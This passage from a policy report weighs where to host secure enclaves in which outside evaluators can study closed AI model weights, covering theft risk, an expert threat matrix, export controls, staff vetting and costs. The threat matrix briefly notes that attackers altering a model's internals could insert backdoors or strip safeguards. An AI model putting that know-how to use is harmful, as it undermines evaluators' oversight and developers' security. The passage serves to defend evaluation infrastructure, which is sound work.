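An additional host raises the risk of theft proportionally more when fewer sites already have the weights. If each site carries a 2 per cent risk, a developer that keeps an unreleased model in one place and adds an outside enclave almost doubles its risk, from 2 to 4 per cent. If it already serves the model from 20 data centres, the risk rises from 33.2 to 34.6 per cent. The objection to a new host is therefore strongest for unreleased models, which are often the ones evaluators most want to study.

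Giving each researcher a copy of the weights is the extreme case. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure.

A shared site reduces the number of targets but makes the remaining one more valuable. Suppose five developers each need an outside host, and each site again has a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft. With five separate hosts, the yearly chance of losing at least one model is 9.6 per cent, but each break-in yields only one. With a shared host, the chance falls to 2 per cent, but the thief may take all five. If so, the expected loss is 0.1 models a year in both cases. Attackers would try harder to break into a shared site, though five developers could pay for better security than one. If the attackers' extra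 effort raised the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be half a model a year. Separate machines and keys for each developer would make it harder to steal everything at once.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Hosts may use the same chips and enclave software, or give the same contractor an account, so one flaw or stolen password could give access to several sites. Such links bring the risk of a single model being stolen below the figures in the table, because five sites that were always breached together would be no riskier than one.

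Attackers who can choose their target are likely to pick the least secure site, so adding one weak host can greatly increase the risk of theft. If four sites each have a 1 per cent chance of a breach and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one breach is about 13.5 per cent, assuming breaches are independent, and most of that comes from the fifth site. A developer should therefore ask whether a proposed host is less secure than the places that already hold the weights.

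A break-in also doesn't always give the thief usable weights, because encrypted weights are useless without the key or a physical attack on the running machine.

### Which access worries the experts?

The calculation treats all breaches alike, but Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and lingering access. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops in late 2025. Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger, and "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings.

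| Type of access | Theft | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Not rated | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

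Hurel and colleagues rank changing a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, because an attacker could insert a backdoor or remove the safeguards. For theft alone, they rate reading the internals as riskier. The ratings are expert judgements that they describe as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. They did not consider testing by government regulators, so applying their matrix to a safety institute or a national laboratory requires some extrapolation.

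An outside enclave has an advantage over the developer's own systems when researchers need to change a model. In the enclave, they alter a separate copy that the operator later deletes, so their changes cannot reach the model that customers use. On the developer's systems, somebody has to maintain that separation carefully.

The disadvantage of outside hosting is that each host adds people with access to the computing infrastructure. Such access scores high for both stolen credentials and lingering access, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

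They also make the developer solely responsible for every technical control they list, including enclaves, hardware login keys and credentials that expire automatically. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for security screening and contract terms. This division makes sense if the developer runs the machines, but a developer cannot make an account expire on a system that someone else administers. Any outside operator would have to take over most of these tasks, and the developer would need a way to check that they were done.

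A large cloud company already has tools for managing credentials, and a nonprofit would do better to use those than to build its own. A government host can apply the controls it uses for other sensitive work, but the developer may be largely unable to verify them, especially on a classified network. Tampering needs more attention with any host, because Hurel and colleagues list no controls specifically for it, though their advice to confine fine-tuning to a sandbox would help.

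### The rule on weights that came and went

As of December 2026, American export rules have no classification specifically for closed weights. They had one for nearly two years, though the government never enforced it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that a companion provision extended American control to some weights produced abroad. The rule exempted open weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies could have stored the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions.

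The rule's main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the department did not specify what would happen to the control on weights.

But a press release does not repeal a regulation. In May 2026 GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It warned exporters of covered weights that the government has five years to bring a case. A developer that sent weights to a foreign host in this period would have been relying on the department's promise not to enforce the rule.

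The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091.

The department can still restrict a particular model, as it did in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says using these powers to restrict every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.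 It also suggests the bureau could publish a control for models above a certain capability, so a host should plan for the possibility that closed weights become controlled again.

### Does using the weights count as receiving them?

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads a controlled design in Boston, the release counts as an export to Canada.

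Suppose a French academic uses an enclave in Virginia to run a deception probe on a closed model, then leaves with a list of scores. Under the bureau's traditional approach, this is probably not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also treated remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export. In June 2026 Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the bureau lacked that power.

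In its letter to Anthropic, the department took the opposite view and treated a foreign user's access to a hosted model as a release of the model. On that reading, the French academic receives an export no matter how well the enclave hides the weights. A customer challenged the letter in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew it a week later. The withdrawal ended the restriction but did not settle whether the department's reading was legally correct.

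White-box research is harder to classify than ordinary use. The Harvard essay says that direct access to weights is probably a release, and its argument about ordinary users rests partly on the fact that they never see the weights, architecture or source code. Raw activations and gradients can reveal some of the architecture and weights, while scores from a probe reveal much less. An enclave that gave researchers only probe scores would therefore be legally safer but less useful.

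Someone could argue that even opening the weights file is not a deemed export. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily understand, and weights are similarly hard for people to understand. I know of no ruling on this argument.

 

The legal test can also be a poor guide to the security risk from a host's own staff. Under the bureau's 2016 reasoning, a foreign administrator who could copy the weights but never looks at them has received nothing, yet that administrator is a far greater security concern than the visiting academic.

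Now that 4E091 is gone, a release of closed weights to a French or Singaporean researcher would probably not need a licence, unless the department issued another letter or the researcher had links to a sanctioned organisation or a military-intelligence service.

If the department issued another letter, it would disrupt an enclave less than a public service. Anthropic had to shut out everyone, but an enclave operator with a few dozen named users could suspend only those the order covered. Foreign academics could still be worse off than foreign employees of large companies. On 26 June the department exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, but an independent academic works for no such organisation.

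### At home, with an ally or under joint control

Hosting an American model in the United States avoids sending the weights abroad and may avoid creating another site. Foreign evaluators can connect remotely or visit, but their access then depends on the American government, which showed in June that it was willing to cut off allies as well as adversaries. RUSI objects that treating access as a national security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

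The European Union's AI Office has the strongest reason to worry about losing access to an American enclave. It can demand access to a model's weights, but a new US order could stop its staff in the middle of an investigation. The developer would then have to disobey either the EU or the US government.

Moving the enclave to Europe would not by itself protect European access from an American order. The June letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, and an American developer that held the decryption key would have to withhold it. To be safe from such an order, the EU would need the key or a readable copy of the weights, which is what the developer least wants to give it. With a European site, though, European staff could inspect the machines and guard the building, and European courts could protect the evidence.

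Sending weights to Europe is also more clearly an export than letting a European use them in Virginia. American rules generally do not treat storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and is not stored in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. That exemption might cover an encrypted file in a European data centre, but it is less likely to cover an enclave, which has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

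Singapore's AI Safety Institute has less need for a local copy, since it has already tested Gemini through an enclave without holding the weights. For white-box research, it could ask for the same arrangement with a richer interface. Building its own site has become harder because the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The case is unrelated to the institute, but it could make developers more reluctant to send their weights there.

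Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The institute could therefore rent machines in an American cloud company's Singapore data centre more easily than it could import its own. It would gain a local site, but an American company would still be the custodian.

An enclave under international control would give smaller countries more influence. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May 2026 meeting wanted involvement from beyond Western institutions and discussed the idea of an evaluation company or AI institute. A treaty could protect the site from searches by the host country, as agreements do for United Nations offices, and could set admission rules that no single government could change quickly.

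The member governments would have to trust one another's staff, however, and a site holding several countries' models would be an attractive target for any of their intelligence services. Chinese participation would be the hardest case. The November rule restricts chips for data centres that supply organisations based in China with computing power above the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. A small enclave could stay below that threshold, but American developers and their government would probably still refuse Chinese participation.

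Splitting the decryption key among several bodies would reduce the danger from any one of them. Suppose five bodies each hold a share and any three shares can rebuild the key. If each body has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief in a year, the chance that a thief gets enough shares to rebuild the key is about 0.008 per cent, compared with a 9.6 per cent chance of theft if each body held the whole key. Any three bodies could also block a study by refusing to take part. The split protects the key only while it is in pieces, so it still matters who guards the running machines. No country has yet agreed to host such a site, and an evaluator with a model to test next month could not wait through several years of negotiation.

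### Who checks the staff?

Outside evaluators are only a small part of the insider risk, because a company's own employees can also steal its secrets. In 2025 American prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading developers were only approaching the third of RAND's five security levels, the one that covers insiders and advanced criminal groups. That estimate is now eighteen months old. Thiergart also said that a very high proportion of developers' technical staff are not American citizens, and that some of them are in roles that would otherwise be hard to fill. Excluding all foreigners would therefore hurt developers as well as evaluators. Thiergart instead favours new forms of screening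 that such employees could pass.

Federal law generally forbids American hosts from favoring citizens over permanent residents or refugees in hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

A developer knows its own employees well, but many of them may be able to access readable weights, and it has little time to get to know visitors. A cloud company has far more staff, but a hardware enclave limits the risk to those who can physically access the machines or change their firmware. Some cloud companies already use specially screened staff for government customers, and a developer could ask for the same.

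A nonprofit has the fewest staff to vet but the weakest means of vetting them. A commercial background check can confirm a job history or find a criminal record, but it will rarely reveal a tie to a foreign intelligence service. Small teams also struggle to ensure that two people approve every sensitive action, especially when someone is away. The developer could provide the second approval, but that would give it another veto.

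Governments can investigate their own staff more deeply than other hosts can. National laboratories already employ many people with clearances. Britain's standard clearance for secret material usually requires several years of residence, so it excludes fewer foreigners than the American system. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry, and the delay would be a bigger problem for an academic who needs access for only 20 days.

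Most academics should not need extensive vetting. Someone who submits code for review and receives a list of scores can do limited damage, so checking their identity, employer, funding and conflicts of interest may be enough. The people who approve that code, administer the machines or hold the keys need much closer scrutiny, and the operator should repeat their checks while they remain in the job.

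## What would each hosting arrangement cost?

Hosting an enclave has five costs: computing, premises and security, staff, legal work and code review, and machine time that is paid for but unused. Cloud companies publish prices for computing, but estimates of the other costs are much rougher because they have to start from salaries, grants and a few known budgets.

### A month with a large model

Pour Demain's test with Tinfoil in June 2026 used a model of realistic size, GLM-5.1. It has about 744 billion weights, which need about 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A node (a single server) with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes, or 141 per GPU, which leaves about 384 for the model's working memory. At two bytes per weight, the model would need a second node, which would double the cost.

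In early December 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, charged $65.12 an hour for such a node, or $47,538 for a month of 730 hours. *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)* (Peterson, 2026) lists 12 providers charging between $3.85 and $10.85 per GPU-hour, so a month on one node could cost from about $22,500 to $63,400. CoreWeave also rents spare "spot" capacity at $23.68 an hour, which a cloud company can take back at short notice. An interrupted enclave loses whatever was in its memory and has to go through attestation again, so spot machines suit short tests better than long experiments.

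Rents have been rising. A year earlier, CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed an eight-H200 node at $50.44 an hour. Amazon Web Services (AWS) raised its hourly price for a reserved node from $34.61 to $39.80 early in 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $47.76 in most regions, so a nonprofit that budgeted at last year's prices would run out of money early.

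These prices are for ordinary nodes, and a hardware enclave may cost extra. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an on-demand surcharge of $0.98 per H100 per hour. But Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* offers confidential H100s only as spot machines or to customers who wait for capacity, and the surcharge is then $0.39 or $0.46. GLM-5.1 would not fit on these machines, because Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* allows only one H100 per confidential machine and no clusters. In *GPU TEE*, the specialist host Phala listed confidential H200s at $2.56 to $2.66 an hour in October 2025. That price is out of date, but it suggests the enclave feature need not be expensive.

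Developers keep the size of their best closed models secret, so outsiders can't price the nodes needed to run one. A model with five trillion weights would probably need six nodes, which would cost about $285,000 a month.

### How much does encryption add?

McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells the platform, report that confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in normal running and by 33.4 per cent with interpretability tools attached. The slowdowns were slightly larger in another configuration in the same test, for which they give running times.

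| How the model ran | Encryption off | Encryption on | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One instruction at a time, without the tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One instruction at a time, with the tools | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tools force the processor to send the GPU its instructions separately, which made the run take 3.5 times as long as a normal run even without encryption. With encryption it took 4.9 times as long, so about two thirds of the extra time came from how the tools run the model. At CoreWeave's price, a job that normally needs 100 hours would cost $6,512 without the tools or encryption, about $22,900 with the tools, and about $31,700 with both. Researchers using the same tools on the developer's own machines would also face the first increase, so it is not a cost of using an enclave.

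Better software could probably remove much of the second increase. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers under study in the slow mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a slowdown of 35 to 39 per cent when one of these newer GPUs received its instructions one at a time. The slowdown fell below 1 per cent when the GPU replayed recorded instructions and the software had patches for confidential mode.

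Evaluators who use unpatched software may get worse performance than these averages. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured delays between word fragments that were about 30 per cent longer when the machine was busy and more than 100 per cent longer when it had few requests to handle, as it would with a small research group trying one prompt at a time. Most of these figures come from one run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

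Fine-tuning also slows down. When Verma and Drean fine-tuned a 31-billion-weight model on eight H200s, training speed fell by 18 per cent if they retrained all the weights and by 32.3 per cent if they trained only a small set of added weights. People usually choose the second method to save money, but the slowdown means renting the machine for 48 per cent longer than the same job would otherwise take.

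### When does buying become cheaper?

NVIDIA publishes no list price for these machines. Peterson prices an eight-H200 system at $293,000 in one place and $350,000 to $450,000 in another. The system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so its electricity costs about $1.33 an hour at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose the buyer keeps the machine for three years, or 26,280 hours, and it is then worthless. Let P be the purchase price, r the hourly rent, e the hourly cost of electricity and u the share of hours in use. Renting costs 26,280 × u × r, and buying costs P + 26,280 × u × e. Buying is cheaper when

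u > P / (26,280 × (r − e)).

| Provider | Rent per hour | Rent per month | Break-even use if the machine costs $293,000 | Break-even use if it costs $450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | $31.92 | $23,302 | 36% | 56% |
| AWS, reserved | $47.76 | $34,865 | 24% | 37% |
| CoreWeave | $65.12 | $47,538 | 17% | 27% |
| Microsoft Azure | $84.80 | $61,904 | 13% | 21% |

Three evaluations a year, each lasting the EU Code's 20 business days, would occupy the node for about 23 per cent of the year. At that level of use, buying is cheaper than renting from CoreWeave if the machine costs less than about $386,000. If the host runs the node only during an eight-hour working day, use falls to 5.5 per cent and renting is cheaper in every case in the table.

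The formula also excludes the cost of the building and staff. AVERI's fundraising target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including everything else the organisation buys. A node bought for $293,000 and busy every hour for three years would save about $461,000 a year compared with CoreWeave's rent, so one extra employee at AVERI's average cost would cancel the saving. A technician or guard would cost less, but staffing a single guard post day and night takes more than four full-time people. A host with one node should therefore rent unless it needs physical control of the machine for security.

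### Guards, lawyers and reviewers

Anyone who rents from a cloud company is also paying for its building and guards. Stricter premises can add little to the price. For a node with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, AWS charges $112.32 an hour in its ordinary American regions and $117, about 4 per cent more, in GovCloud, its separate regions for sensitive government work. However, GovCloud is not a classified network, and its price does not include a guard chosen by the developer to watch the machine.

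An accredited secure room is harder to price, and Volkov and colleagues left the costing for later. The room might not need to be large, because only the evaluators and their terminals have to be inside it and the GPUs can stay in a data centre. A useful estimate would separate the one-off cost of construction and accreditation from the yearly cost of staffing, because an evaluator could share the one-off cost with many later users.

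Staff time is likely to cost more than computing in most studies. At AVERI's average, one person costs about $8,900 a week, so a month's rent for the node would pay for just over five weeks of one person's work. If the developer and the evaluator each assigned two people to three weeks of contract negotiation and code review, the cost would be about $107,000. The three weeks are a guess. Legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck in the Gemini pilot, but the partners have not published the hours they spent. Knowing those hours would improve a cost estimate more than another encryption benchmark would.

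Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. A month on the GLM-5.1 node would cost less than 5 per cent of that.

### Paying for a machine that waits

Many evaluations need very little computing. The example in the first section had 2,000 questions, each using 500 tokens (word fragments) including the answer, for a total of one million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* measured 572 tokens a second per GPU on a closely related model under load. At that speed, an eight-GPU node would process a million tokens in less than four minutes, for about $4 at CoreWeave's price. Even if tools and encryption made the test five times slower, it would finish in under 20 minutes.

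An evaluator who rents the node for a month to run that test once pays almost entirely for idle time. In real studies, evaluators rerun tests, follow up odd results and sometimes give the model long tasks, so they use far more computing. But the node still sits idle for a lot of the time while people do their part of the work.

The cheapest remedy is to rent GPUs only after the contracts are finished and both sides have approved the code. Until then, evaluators can write and debug their tests on a mock model, as the participants did in the 2024 rehearsal. The timing matters most with reserved machines, because AWS charges the whole reservation fee at booking. If the developer's lawyers are a week late, the customer loses about $8,000.

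The host can also switch the node off between sessions. Verma and Drean tested two routes for moving data into a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, and the faster one reached 15 gigabytes a second. At that speed, transferring GLM-5.1's weights would take about 50 seconds. Fetching and decrypting the file takes longer, but probably not long enough to justify paying for the node all night. Keeping the encrypted file in CoreWeave's storage would cost about $45 a month.

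### Who pays under each host?

| Host | Machines and building | Staff, legal work and code review | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Each side pays its own people | Developer, which can give the machines other work |
| Commercial cloud | Whoever launches the enclave | Each side pays its own people | Whoever launched the enclave |
| Nonprofit | Donors, or developers through fees | The nonprofit pays the operator's staff; each side pays its own | The nonprofit, unless it rents by the hour |
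| Safety institute | Taxpayers, perhaps with computing that developers donate | Taxpayers for the institute; the developer and any academics for their own people | Taxpayers |
| National laboratory | Taxpayers, or the sponsor if it wants the results kept private | Taxpayers for the laboratory; the developer for its cleared staff | Taxpayers, though the laboratory's own scientists may use the time |

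The possible hosts have very different budgets. Renting the GLM-5.1 node for a year at CoreWeave's on-demand price would cost about $570,000. That is nearly 9 per cent of the $6.5 million a year that AVERI hoped to spend, and about 6 per cent of NDIF's entire $9 million grant.

Governments can spend more, though not all of them have. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. After paying its staff, the agency would have had little left for custody of frontier models.

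National laboratories spend far more on computing. The contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, was worth about $600 million. The laboratories buy such machines for other work, so an evaluation would add only a small part of their cost. Ten of the 2,560 chips in Los Alamos's Venado, or 0.4 per cent, would have enough memory for GLM-5.1. The larger additional costs would be clearances, escorts and the time of the scientists who check the results.

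### Why sharing helps, and why the developer may be cheapest

Each organisation that builds an enclave has to solve many of the same problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists checking attestation, managing keys, keeping secure logs and documenting compliance, and recommends shared infrastructure for them. A common facility would pay for this work once.

Sharing also spreads the cost of guards and technicians. If they and the building cost $1.5 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, a facility with one node would always cost more than renting from CoreWeave. A facility with ten nodes at $293,000 each would break even with renting if the nodes were in use 44 per cent of the time. Rival developers would not have to share a machine at the same time, because the operator could wipe it and issue new keys between studies.

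But using ten nodes 44 per cent of the time would take about 58 four-week studies a year if each study needs one node. By May 2026, CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations in total. If much larger models needed six nodes per study, perhaps ten studies a year would be enough to reach the same level of use. Even so, the operators of a common facility would be wise to rent at first and buy only once they know the demand. The pilot facility that *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes could measure that demand and the hours reviewers spend on each study.

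Hosting may add the least cost for the developer. It already has machines that can run the model, software written for them, a guarded building and engineers who know the system. Any other host has to reproduce some of this. When the evaluator leaves, the developer can use the GPUs for customers or its own research, so it pays little for idle time.

OpenAI's visitors in the Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days, more than eight times the monthly rent of the GLM-5.1 node. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, since customers pay more for computing than it costs to run the machines. This doesn't hold during a GPU shortage, when the developer could have sold each hour given to evaluators or used it for research. Shortages are most likely in the weeks before a release, when evaluators most need the machines.
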